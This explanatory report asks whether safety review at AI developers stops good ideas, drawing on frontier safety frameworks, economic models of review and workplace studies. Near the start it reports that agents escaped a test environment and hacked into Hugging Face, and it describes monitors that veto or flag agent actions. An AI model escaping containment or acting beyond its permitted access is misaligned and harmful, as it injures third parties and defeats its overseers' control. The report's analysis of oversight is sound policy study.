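# Does safety oversight suppress innovation at AI developers, and how can one tell it from healthy supervision?

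## What is safety oversight at an AI developer, and when does it suppress innovation?

Safety oversight is any check by people other than a project's own team, inside or outside the company, that can question, delay, change or stop work because of its risks. At companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the team that builds a model does not decide alone whether to train or release it. Colleagues from other teams test the model for dangerous abilities, committees read the results, and outside organisations sometimes get access before the public does. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, receive the most oversight.

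Formal oversight of this kind is recent. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then built on those frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic added checks after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new checks revived an old worry that reviewers who can stop a harmful project can also stop a useful one, perhaps without noticing.

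In this report, an idea is good if its benefit to everyone affected exceeds its harm, and bad if its benefit is less than its harm. Oversight suppresses innovation to the extent that it stops good ideas, spoils them, or keeps people from proposing them.

### One project, from idea to release

In a hypothetical case, four engineers at a large developer want the company's assistant to be able to log in to a user's household accounts, compare the bills with what other suppliers charge, and switch to a cheaper supplier. Many people overpay, so this would help them. But the agent would also hold passwords, spend money, and read web pages written by strangers, some of whom would plant instructions for it.

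The engineers first need permission to train. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also held that frontier training should run without live internet access. Under that rule, the engineers could not let their agent practise on real suppliers' websites and would have to build imitations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

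The next stage is testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend the frontier, and new features significant enough to make an earlier safety report out of date. The bill-switching agent might or might not qualify. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, decides doubtful cases. If the project qualifies, testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They may add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If it does not qualify, this stage adds almost no work for the engineers.

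Using the agent inside the company can also require approval. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before large internal rollouts of models that have reached certain capability levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Another form of oversight is launch review. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate routes for models and products. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while central risk experts and product-level forums handle the many applications. Reviewers of a bill-switching agent would mostly ask about ordinary harm, such as a payment to a fraudster. They might accept safeguards like those in Google's browsing agent for Chrome, where a second model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes actions that do not fit the user's intent, and the user must confirm payments, social media posts and any use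 of passwords.

Suppose a developer's engineers write a paper on how planted web text can hijack an AI agent. A reviewer who holds it back because attackers could use it as a manual is exercising safety oversight, but one who holds it back because it would help a competitor is not. Outsiders could not tell from the paper's absence alone which reason applied.

Outside evaluators and governments usually examine the model underneath a feature and leave the feature itself to the company. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model and commissioned assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Some of this oversight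 is now backed by law, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a written rule that sets what a company must do when its models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI's version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use by staff. A model counts as Critical if it can, say, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened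 real-world systems without human help. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and its 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision.

Oversight arrangements differ between companies and keep changing. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic rewrote its policy around published risk reports in February, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, the power to request outside review of those reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI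 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI reserves its thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A bill-switching agent is unlikely to cause harm anywhere near that scale. So these thresholds, the best-documented part of oversight, may barely affect most product ideas. Launch review does affect them, but it leaves much less of a public record.

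### Good and bad ideas, stopped and allowed

Any check that can stop a project has four possible outcomes.

| | Stopped or never tried | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Good idea | Error of omission | Benefit gained |
| Bad idea | Harm avoided | Error of commission |

Reviewers have a reason to block too much if they expect blame only for visible mistakes. Harm from something they allowed tends to become public, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but nobody complains about losing a useful feature they never heard of.

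Healthy supervision is oversight that stops or improves bad ideas while losing little benefit from good ones, relative to the harm it prevents. Suppose staff propose 100 ideas in a year, 90 good and 10 bad, and reviewers stop 9 of the good ones and 8 of the bad. Most of their rejections are mistakes. But if each good idea is worth 1 unit to society and each bad one would do 20 units of net harm, the review prevents 160 units of harm and loses 9 of benefit. If each bad idea would do only 1 unit of harm, the same decisions lose 9 units of benefit to prevent 8 of harm, before counting staff time. An error rate that is healthy for a model that can break into power stations could therefore be wasteful for an agent that compares electricity tariffs.

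### Five effects

Outright refusal, the effect people usually picture, hardly exists on paper. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Still, engineers who have to come back four times with more evidence may give up, ending the project even though nobody rejected it.

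Delay is more common and easier to see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The harm from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. A good feature that arrives a month late loses a month of use, or all of its use if a newer model has made it obsolete by then.

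Redesign can turn a bad idea into a good one. Requiring confirmation before each payment would make the bill-switching agent much less dangerous, but requiring it before every click would also remove most of the agent's usefulness.

Reviews and safeguards also take up staff and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Anthropic moved technical employees to security, safety and alignment projects during a delay it announced in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This diversion is hard to trace because the project that loses engineers and chips may be one that no reviewer ever looked at.

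Withholding ideas before submission is the hardest effect to see. The four engineers hear that a similar feature spent half a year in review, so they propose something duller. No reviewer has seen the original idea, and there is no record of its rejection. This is one form of a chilling effect, in which people hold back permissible work because they expect trouble, cost or delay from review. If the idea was bad, nothing is lost, since deterring bad proposals is part of what review is for. But an outsider can't distinguish this from the loss of a good idea, which can in principle happen even when reviewers approve everything they receive.

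Counts of launches or refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether oversight suppresses innovation. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the pace of model releases. But a fall in launches could also mean that reviewers stopped bad products, that the company merged several small releases into a large one, or that it ran short of chips, and none of those is suppression of good ideas. A company may have no refusals on record because its staff propose only sound projects, because its reviewers approve anything, or because its staff have learned what not to ask for. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happened to the ideas, including those that never reached a reviewer.

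### Value to the company and value to society

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training its next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped, and Reuters reported a rise of about 10% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had been volatile since the company's stock market debut earlier that month. Even a reliable measure of the market's reaction would show only how investors expected the delay to affect Anthropic's profits, not how it would affect the patients, programmers or small firms who would have used the model, or the strangers whom a dangerous model might have hurt.

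A feature's value to the company can be higher or lower than its value to society. A feature can earn well while harming people who are not customers, as the July break-in harmed Hugging Face. A feature for a small group of disabled users might earn next to nothing and still be a very good idea. Competition widens the gap. If a company holds back its bill-switching agent and a rival ships an equally safe one the following week, the company loses the market, but society has waited only a week.

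Whether oversight suppresses innovation also depends on what counts as innovation. Google's User Alignment Critic is a new technique, and so is OpenAI's layered monitoring, in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If innovation is measured only by product launches, the work on both counts purely as a loss. Both should count as innovation if they work, and more so if they make possible products that would otherwise be too risky to release. A tool that someone builds only to satisfy a checklist should not count.

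### Brake or rubber stamp

Some people think that safety review now slows useful work. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", with a significant number of workloads still on hold. Critics can also argue that the benefits of a withheld model are fairly certain while many of the feared harms are conjectural, and that each added review is another chance for a project to stall, even if it has passed all the others. Rules can also undermine the safety work they require. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its mandatory evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed and poorer testing. A developer that slows down alone may also let others take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports this fear among American companies and policymakers, who see Chinese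 developers closing the gap.

The opposite complaint, that commercial pressure makes review too weak, has a longer history. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US State Department in which a worker at an unnamed developer said its approach to safety was lax because it did not want to slow down. An expert with direct knowledge of one developer told the same investigators that the developer was gaming its safety tests. Axios reported that by 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition stating that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

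Such critics also point to who makes the decisions. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety group, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, a change that divided safety experts when Fortune (2025) covered it. To use this clause, OpenAI must announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

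Both complaints could be true of the same company. Commercial pressure is strongest behind the flagship model, which investors are waiting for and rivals are racing to match. Four engineers building a bill-switching agent have far less pressure behind their work, so a reviewer can delay their feature even without the power to delay the flagship. Such a company would make errors of commission on its most dangerous work and errors of omission on its most harmless, and neither would show in its overall approval rate.

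## How can a review stop ideas that nobody ever submits?

An author may drop an idea before submitting it because of how they expect reviewers to respond. The four engineers with the bill-switching agent have to decide how hard to work on the idea, how daring to make it and whether to write it up, and each decision depends on what they expect from review. Economists have modelled all of these decisions, mostly with companies, courts and governments in mind. The models show when to expect good ideas to be lost and what traces the loss would leave, but they contain no data on AI developers, so they cannot show how many ideas are lost there.

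### Why people search less when a superior may overrule them

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a superior and a subordinate choosing among several projects that look alike at first. Some would be bad for one or the other, so neither wants to pick blindly. The subordinate can investigate, and his effort e, a number between 0 and 1, is also his probability of learning what every project is worth. The superior learns the same with probability E. If she does, she picks her favourite. Otherwise, she approves his recommendation, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing.

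The subordinate's effort therefore matters only when the superior has not learned enough to choose for herself, which happens with probability 1 − E. Suppose his favourite project is worth b to him and his effort costs him e²/2, so that each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. A little more effort brings him (1 − E)b per unit and costs him e per unit, and he stops where the two are equal:

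e = (1 − E)b

If b is 0.8 and E is 0.25, his effort is 0.6. If E rises to 0.75, his effort falls to 0.2. This happens even if he isn't afraid of anyone, because his work makes a difference less often.

Suppose that in 100 such pairs, superiors who have learned the facts always reject the recommendation. When E is 0.25, 60 subordinates come up with a proposal, superiors overrule 15 of them, and 45 proposals go ahead. When E is 0.75, only 20 subordinates do, superiors again overrule 15, and 5 proposals go ahead. The number of overrulings stays at 15 even though 40 proposals have disappeared. Aghion and Tirole themselves warn that anyone who counts overrulings has to correct for subordinates who censor themselves because they know their favourite project will not go through. When a superior gains more time or expertise to interfere, the number of proposals and the amount of work behind them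 should visibly change.

Safety review differs from this model in an important way, because a superior in the model has projects of her own. Once she knows the facts, she carries out the project she prefers, so closer supervision produces more projects in total (80 per 100 pairs, against 70). A safety reviewer who rejects a project usually has no other project to replace it. But a safety reviewer should also have no favourite project, and so less reason to overrule people.

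Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates show more initiative when the superior is too busy to check everything. They argue that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because overload makes the superior's promise not to interfere believable. Urgency has a similar effect, because the superior spends less time investigating a product before approving it if it will soon be obsolete. A subordinate whose project she would dislike might therefore hold it back until the last moment, and she might grow suspicious of late proposals. If AI developers work like this, proposals that arrive just before a launch date should get unusually light review, or unusually heavy review if reviewers have noticed this tactic.

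### A veto over harmful projects only

Suppose instead that the overseer can veto only harmful projects and never makes a mistake. One in ten of the engineers' ideas is harmful, and they can't tell which until they have done the work. Their effort is now rewarded nine times in ten, so it falls from 0.8 without review to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they can tell in advance, review deters only the harmful ideas, and they search for harmless ones with the full effort of 0.8.

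If the overseer also mistakenly vetoes a quarter of the harmless ideas, effort on harmless ideas falls to 0.6, the same as under the superior who interfered a quarter of the time. So a strict reviewer need not discourage good work, as long as she is strict about the right projects and staff know it.

A narrow veto can even increase effort. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who already knows of an easy project that would benefit him and harm the superior. For the engineers, this might be an agent that sells users' billing data, worth, say, 0.5 to them. If nobody can stop them, a better project gains them only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so their effort is 0.3. If someone rules out the data sale, their effort rises to 0.8.

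Whether oversight discourages initiative therefore depends a lot on whether people know in advance what is forbidden. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those models, more checking always improves behaviour. A rule against selling billing data fits that description. Judging whether a new kind of agent is safe enough is more like choosing between unfamiliar projects. I expect most launch reviews to involve both.

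An overseer with a narrow mandate may not stick to it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who deals with a subordinate only once overrules him whenever she knows the facts and prefers something else. She holds back only if she will deal with many subordinates and wants a reputation for interfering only when it is justified. A testable implication is that submissions should depend on how reviewers have treated harmless projects, and that a run of refusals of plainly dangerous ones should not discourage people from submitting.

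People may withhold information as well as ideas. In the model, a subordinate helps his superior learn about the projects only if he expects to do better from her informed choice than from his own search. If her choice would give him half of b on average, and his own search has a 0.6 chance of finding a project worth all of b, he keeps quiet. Engineers might similarly submit the agent but say little about the ways it could go wrong. Fear of review would then lead to errors of commission, because reviewers would have less information when judging a dangerous project.

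### Two approvals, or either of two

Most large projects face more than one reviewer. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any of several people can approve a project alone. Even if individual reviewers make the same mistakes in both, the organization as a whole makes different ones.

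Suppose one reviewer passes 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 64% of good ideas pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If either approval is enough, an idea fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good ideas and 51% of bad ones pass. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees and to the cost of evaluating projects. A committee of three that decides by majority passes about 90% of good ideas and 22% of bad ones, which is more accurate than a single reviewer on both but takes three people's time.

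The table below applies these rules to the earlier example of 90 good ideas worth 1 unit each and 10 bad ideas. It leaves out the resources spent on reviewing.

| Rule | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Net benefit if a bad idea does 20 units of harm | Net benefit if a bad idea does 1 unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 12 | 69 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 40 | 57 |
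| Either of two | 96% | 51% | −16 | 81 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 37 | 78 |

Requiring both approvals is the best of these rules when bad ideas are very harmful and the worst when they are not.

These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer reads the first one's opinion and goes along with it, the second approval adds little but delay. One can look for this in a company's records. With independent reviewers, the second approval keeps four-fifths of the good ideas that passed the first review but less than a third of the bad ones. If it cuts good and bad ideas in the same proportion, the second reviewer isn't distinguishing between them.

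A whole industry is more like a polyarchy, because an idea that one company rejects can go ahead at another. Suppose the same idea occurs to staff at five companies, each company requires two approvals, and all the reviewers judge independently. A good idea then has a better than 99% chance of being approved by at least one company, and a bad idea has a 38% chance, even though each company stops 91% of the bad ideas it sees. Real companies share methods and watch one another, so their mistakes are surely less independent than this. Still, when a company rejects a good idea, society may lose much less than the company does, and society may also gain less than the company does from the company's caution.

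### The author's decision to submit

So far every idea has reached the reviewers. But an author has to prepare a case first, and will do so only if

chance of approval × payoff to the author > cost of preparing the case.

Suppose a good idea is worth 10 units to its author, and the tests and paperwork needed to submit it take effort worth 7. With one reviewer, who approves 80% of good ideas, the expected value of submitting is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the author submits. If two reviewers must approve, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, which is less than 7, so the author drops the idea. The reviewers still pass 64% of the good ideas they receive, but this idea's chance of going ahead has fallen from 80% to zero.

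The effect is more gradual when there are many ideas. For example, if 100 good ideas had benefits to their authors spread evenly between 0 and 20, the authors would submit 56 of them to a single reviewer and 45 would pass. If two approvals were required, they would submit 45 and 29 would pass. The second approval would therefore stop 16 more good ideas, about 9 because the test is stricter and 7 because their authors no longer submit them. The company's records would show only that refusals of good ideas had risen from 11 to 16.

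An idea's payoff to its author can differ from its value to society, so review can lead people to withhold the wrong ideas. Under two required approvals, a bad idea has a 9% chance of passing. If it would bring its author 100 units in bonuses or prestige, the expected gain is 9, and the author will still submit it. Meanwhile, the person with the good idea worth 10 has given up. This kind of review deters modest proposals more than harmful ones. A fixed documentation requirement has the same bias, because it weighs most on ideas with small payoffs.

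Delay also affects whether engineers submit an idea. If a six-month wait halves what the feature is worth to them, it affects their decision as much as halving their chance of approval. Requests for more evidence instead increase the work required.

The decision to submit an idea depends on the author's own estimate of the chance of approval. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% when it is really 80% will keep the idea worth 10 to himself and never find out that he was wrong. Such a belief could last for years among colleagues who swap stories about the feature that spent half a year in review. Under this model, submissions should respond to rumours about review as well as to changes in its rules, and the first ideas to disappear should be those with small benefits or a lot of paperwork.

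### How sceptical should a manager be?

Demanding evidence also has a benefit, because reviewers who ask for more often get more. Nayeem (2017), in *Bend Them but Don't Break Them*, modelled an organisation in which workers gather information, managers interpret it and make recommendations, and an executive decides. Writing about the paper in the LSE Business Review, he gives the example of a start-up whose founder hires a designer to build prototypes and a manager to judge them. A manager who is hard to convince forces the designer to produce a better prototype, so the founder makes better decisions. But if the manager demands more than the designer will tolerate, the designer produces nothing.

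Suppose a designer is deciding whether to submit an idea. Approval is worth 10 units of work to him, and he is sure to get it if he meets the manager's demands. He will do the work if the manager demands 9 units, but he will do none if the manager demands 11. Nayeem concludes that the founder should hire the keenest designer available and a moderately sceptical manager, who will typically be more sceptical than the founder herself.

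I find this convincing as an argument against easy approval, but the advice is hard to follow. A manager who asks for slightly too much loses the whole project, while asking for slightly too little only lowers its quality a little, and she can't see where the designer's limit is. A company also tends to apply one standard to many teams, and some will give up long before others. I expect rising demands to improve the quality of submissions at first and then to cut their number sharply, starting with the teams that have least to gain. If submissions improve after review is tightened, the same teams may be doing better work, or the less determined ones may have left.

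### What happens when nobody knows where the limit is

Reviewers often apply standards such as "reasonable" or "sufficient", whose exact meaning staff cannot know in advance. The classic analysis of such standards comes from law. Calfee and Craswell studied people who must choose how much risk to take before they know how strict a court will be, and found that vague standards can make them too cautious or not cautious enough (Calfee and Craswell, 1985, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*; Craswell and Calfee, 1986, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*).

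Suppose the company chooses x, the number of kinds of action that the bill-switching agent may take without asking the user. The company's benefit is 20x − x²/2 and the expected harm to other people is 10x. Benefit minus harm is greatest at x = 10. If the law clearly allowed any x up to 10 and made the company pay for all the harm its product caused whenever x was above 10, the company would choose exactly 10.

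Now suppose that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12, and that the company learns it only after the launch. The court sets the right limit on average, but the company chooses 8. At 10, it would have an even chance of paying for 100 units of harm, an expected cost of 50. Choosing 8 gives up only 22 units of benefit and removes the risk.

Craswell and Calfee's general condition compares two incentives at the level of risk that is best for society, x*. Write L(x) for the harm, L′(x) for the extra harm from a small increase in risk, F(x) for the probability that the limit lies below x, and F′(x) for how fast that probability rises. People are too cautious if

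F′(x*) L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] L′(x*).

The left side is the increase in the chance of being held liable, multiplied by the entire bill. The right side is the extra harm the company can expect not to pay for. In the example these are 0.25 × 100 = 25 and 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the company does better by being cautious.

Change the penalty and the result can reverse, even with the same vague limit:

| What the company pays if it exceeds the limit | Its choice of x (10 is best for society) |
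|---|---|
| All the harm | 8 |
| Only the harm beyond what the limit allowed | 11.4 |
| All the harm, but the court hears of only one violation in five | 18 |

When the company pays only for the excess, a slight violation costs it almost nothing, and the limit may turn out to be generous. When most violations go undiscovered, the company takes the risk. A vaguer limit doesn't always make the company more cautious either. If the limit could be anywhere from 2 to 18, the company that pays for all the harm chooses 9.4, because staying clear of every possible limit would cost too much.

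The same reasoning applies inside a company if we treat a refusal as the penalty. A team that will lose its whole project for overstepping an unclear line should stay well inside it, so where refusals are common, proposals should cluster well below the limit that reviewers actually apply. If reviewers instead trim projects back to the acceptable level, a team loses little by overstepping and has some reason to ask for more than it expects to get, so proposals should often land above the limit. Publishing the limit should move both groups of proposals towards it. Craswell and Calfee also show that risk aversion further encourages caution when the penalty covers all the harm. An engineer whose promotion depends on one project is likely to be more risk-averse than a company with hundreds of projects.

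Over-caution at the margin can do society little harm. In the example, the company's move from 10 to 8 reduces society's net benefit only from 50 to 48, because the last two permissions were worth little more than the harm they did. The company's own benefit falls from 150 to 128. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that vagueness may change a firm's level of compliance only slightly, but the greater chance of disapproval directly reduces its payoff. They think this explains why big companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add the condition that enforcers must be more likely to act on larger violations. Serious losses of good ideas are therefore more likely when vagueness deters people from starting a project than when it makes them trim one.

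Vague rules may not make people more cautious. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article on legal uncertainty, finds that people tend to take more compliant positions when there is less uncertainty, which suggests that some treat an unclear rule as an opportunity. I don't think theory can settle whether caution or opportunism would dominate at an AI developer. That would depend on how often reviewers find out about violations and what they do next.

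### Why review can make people bolder

The engineers might also react to review by taking more risks. For example, a version of their agent that moves money between accounts without asking might have a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing losses. The engineers would gain 10 units if it worked and lose 40 if it didn't. Without review, they expect to lose 5 units, so they do not build it. Then the company appoints a reviewer who passes every safe version and catches four out of five dangerous ones before launch, at no loss to the team. The chance of a harmful launch is now 6%, and the engineers expect to gain 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 units, so they build it.

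This might be an excellent result if the engineers' gains and losses match everyone else's, because a competent reviewer has made it safe to try building a useful product that now exists. But if society would lose 200 units from a harmful launch, its expected loss is 5, and it was better off when the engineers were too nervous to start. Overconfidence in the reviewer makes this worse, since people decide which risks to take based on how good they think the reviewer is.

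The concern that legislators will be more reckless if courts can strike down their laws goes back to an 1893 work by Thayer, according to Ward and Gabel. Fox and Stephenson (2011) modeled this concern formally in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*. Politicians sometimes "posture", which means enacting bold but unwise policies to look competent. *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure* attributes this incentive to less capable politicians. A court that strikes down a bad policy rescues the politician from its consequences, and this "bailout effect" encourages posturing. But voters can also learn from a court's verdict that the policy was unjustified. Fox and Stephenson call this the "legitimation effect", and it can discourage posturing.

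An ambitious engineer could posture in much the same way, by proposing something spectacular, knowing that reviewers will block it if it is dangerous. A refusal does him no harm if managers remember only that he thinks big, but it might harm him a good deal if they learn why the reviewers refused. So the model predicts more reckless proposals where refusals stay private than where managers see the reasons. But publicising refusals would also frighten off people with good but uncertain ideas.

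Boldness can also mean moving fast. Trombetta argues in a working paper that judicial review can push governments to implement contestable policies more aggressively, so that they become hard to reverse. The paper's example is a tariff that takes effect at once and changes prices and supply chains before any court rules on it. Engineers could do something similar by getting much of the company to depend on a tool before it comes up for review. A sign of this would be heavy use of projects before their formal approval, especially those whose approval was in doubt.

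Authors discouraged by review should submit fewer and duller ideas, while those emboldened by it should submit riskier ones and test them less, because they leave that to the reviewers. The total number of submissions can hide both effects. If ten careful teams stop submitting and ten reckless ones start, the total stays the same but the average quality falls. If reviewers respond by becoming stricter, they will put off still more of the careful teams.

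## Do people produce fewer new ideas when supervisors watch them closely?

People under close supervision often try fewer new things and stay closer to what they already know. Researchers have found this in a factory, in laboratories and in the patent records of listed companies, though not everywhere they looked. Nearly all of them counted electronic devices, patents or judges' scores instead of counting ideas directly, and any of these measures can change while the number of ideas stays the same.

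Staff may keep a new idea to themselves because someone is watching, or they may propose it and an evaluator who dislikes unfamiliar ideas may reject it. More privacy would help only in the first case.

### Factory workers behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a plant in southern China that was then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world. Its managers had designed it so that they could see everything, with unobstructed views across the enormous factory floors and hat colours that showed each person's rank. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits for a month. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

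Co-workers soon taught the students to do a job one way when a manager was watching and a faster way the rest of the time. At one station, the rules required workers to put a bar-code label on each circuit board's cover, return the board to its rack, and later take every board out to scan it. When nobody was watching, workers scanned the labels before attaching them. One student estimated that this made attaching the labels at least four times as fast.

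Meanwhile, the suggestion boxes stayed empty. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no bonus to protect, and the students never saw a punishment worse than a warning. Workers hid their methods mainly because explaining them to management was more trouble than it was worth. A woman who had worked there for nine years said that workers lacked the kind of data their superiors wanted. This resembles the author's decision in the earlier model, where preparing a case can take more effort than the expected payoff justifies. But these workers still used their ideas in secret, so other lines could not learn from them.

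When Bernstein returned for an experiment, a worker said her line would be much more productive if it had curtains all around it, so he tried it. The factory was running about 16 similar lines over two shifts, and he picked two at random to work behind curtains for five months. Those lines went from an average of 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the other lines stayed between 218 and 219. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. After adjusting in several ways for differences between lines and days, he estimated it at between about 14 and 25 units an hour, or roughly 7% to 12%. Output also rose on the night shift, which believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, so it is unlikely that people worked harder only because they felt singled out.

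New ideas explain only part of the gain. The workers gave about equal credit to quick fixes when something went wrong, to experiments with lasting improvements, and to having fewer interruptions and less to hide. In the first week, the students counted 16 innovations that workers tried out, including some they had been waiting for a chance to try. One line supporter had his team copy down the English error messages they could not read, got an engineering manager to help translate them, and posted the translations next to the computer. Supervision had therefore suppressed the testing and sharing of ideas more clearly than it had stopped people from having them. *The Transparency Trap* (2014), a Harvard Business Review article on Bernstein's research, reports that exposed employees sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

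Two lines in one factory are a small sample. The curtain gave workers privacy while they tried things, though managers could still walk in, and it did not hide the results. Engineers could still follow each line's output on their screens. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement in their monthly report, and many people went inside to see what had changed.

The workers also hid practices that a safety reviewer would want to see. Some cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, which one worker said management required only for show. On one line, the production board showed exactly 240 units every hour, whatever the computer recorded. The workers insisted that their shortcuts caused no quality or safety problems. The count of defect-free units supports their claim about quality, but it doesn't measure injuries. And a bad shortcut in training a frontier model might not come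 to light until after release, unlike one on an assembly line, which soon produces a faulty device.

### Expecting a verdict

In *Effects of External Evaluation on Artistic Creativity* (1979), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether people are less creative when they expect someone to judge their work, which is different from being watched while they do it. She asked women students to make paper collages and told some of them that artists would evaluate the work. Artists then rated all the collages for creativity. Students who expected an evaluation generally made less creative collages, except for a group she had told exactly what the judges would look for. That group's collages scored highly, but the students were more or less following instructions.

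Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield compared the effects of evaluation and the presence of other people in *Social Influences on Creativity* (1990). People who expected experts to evaluate their work made less creative poems and collages, while the evidence that working near others or being watched had this effect was weaker. If that holds at an AI developer, a colleague looking over an engineer's shoulder would reduce her creativity less than knowing that a committee will grade her work.

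Safety reviewers do not grade originality, though. An engineer who expects hard questions about how her bill-switching agent stores passwords could be just as inventive about how it compares tariffs. The students were working on short tasks that did not affect their careers, so the laboratory results give little idea of how large the effect is at work.

Falk and Kosfeld studied a different reaction, resentment, in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory game, an agent has 120 points and decides how many to give up, and a principal receives two points for each one given up. Before the agent decides, the principal can either trust him or impose a minimum, such as 10 points. When the principal imposed the 10-point minimum, the average amount given up fell from about 23 points to under 18, although a purely selfish agent would have given 10 points instead of nothing. Many agents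 took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less.

This game measures goodwill rather than creativity, because agents don't have to produce ideas. Goodwill matters for ideas because nobody can order an engineer to think of something. But agents did not hold back in the same way when the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum. They disliked the principal's choice to control them. Staff may therefore accept a rule that applies to every frontier model more readily than extra checks that a reviewer has invented for their project.

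### Analysts and patents

Financial analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and investors tend to sell shares in a company that misses the forecast. Research costs money now and brings in revenue later, if at all, so a manager who is about to miss a forecast may be tempted to cut research. But analysts can also make an obscure project easier to defend by explaining it to investors.

He and Tian (2013), in *The dark side of analyst coverage*, tested which effect was stronger in the United States. Companies followed by more analysts produced fewer patents, and those patents received fewer citations. In a 2012 draft, they reported that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage was associated with 10.2% fewer patents the next year and 22.8% fewer citations to them.

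To rule out the possibility that companies with few ideas simply attract more analysts, He and Tian looked at companies that lost an analyst because a brokerage had closed or merged, which had nothing to do with the companies' own research. Patenting held up better at these companies than at similar ones that had kept all their analysts. The effect of coverage was much stronger when a company was about to narrowly miss its earnings target, and weaker when its managers were hard to remove or its main shareholders followed the business closely. These results fit the idea that managers cut research because they feared the consequences of a bad quarter.

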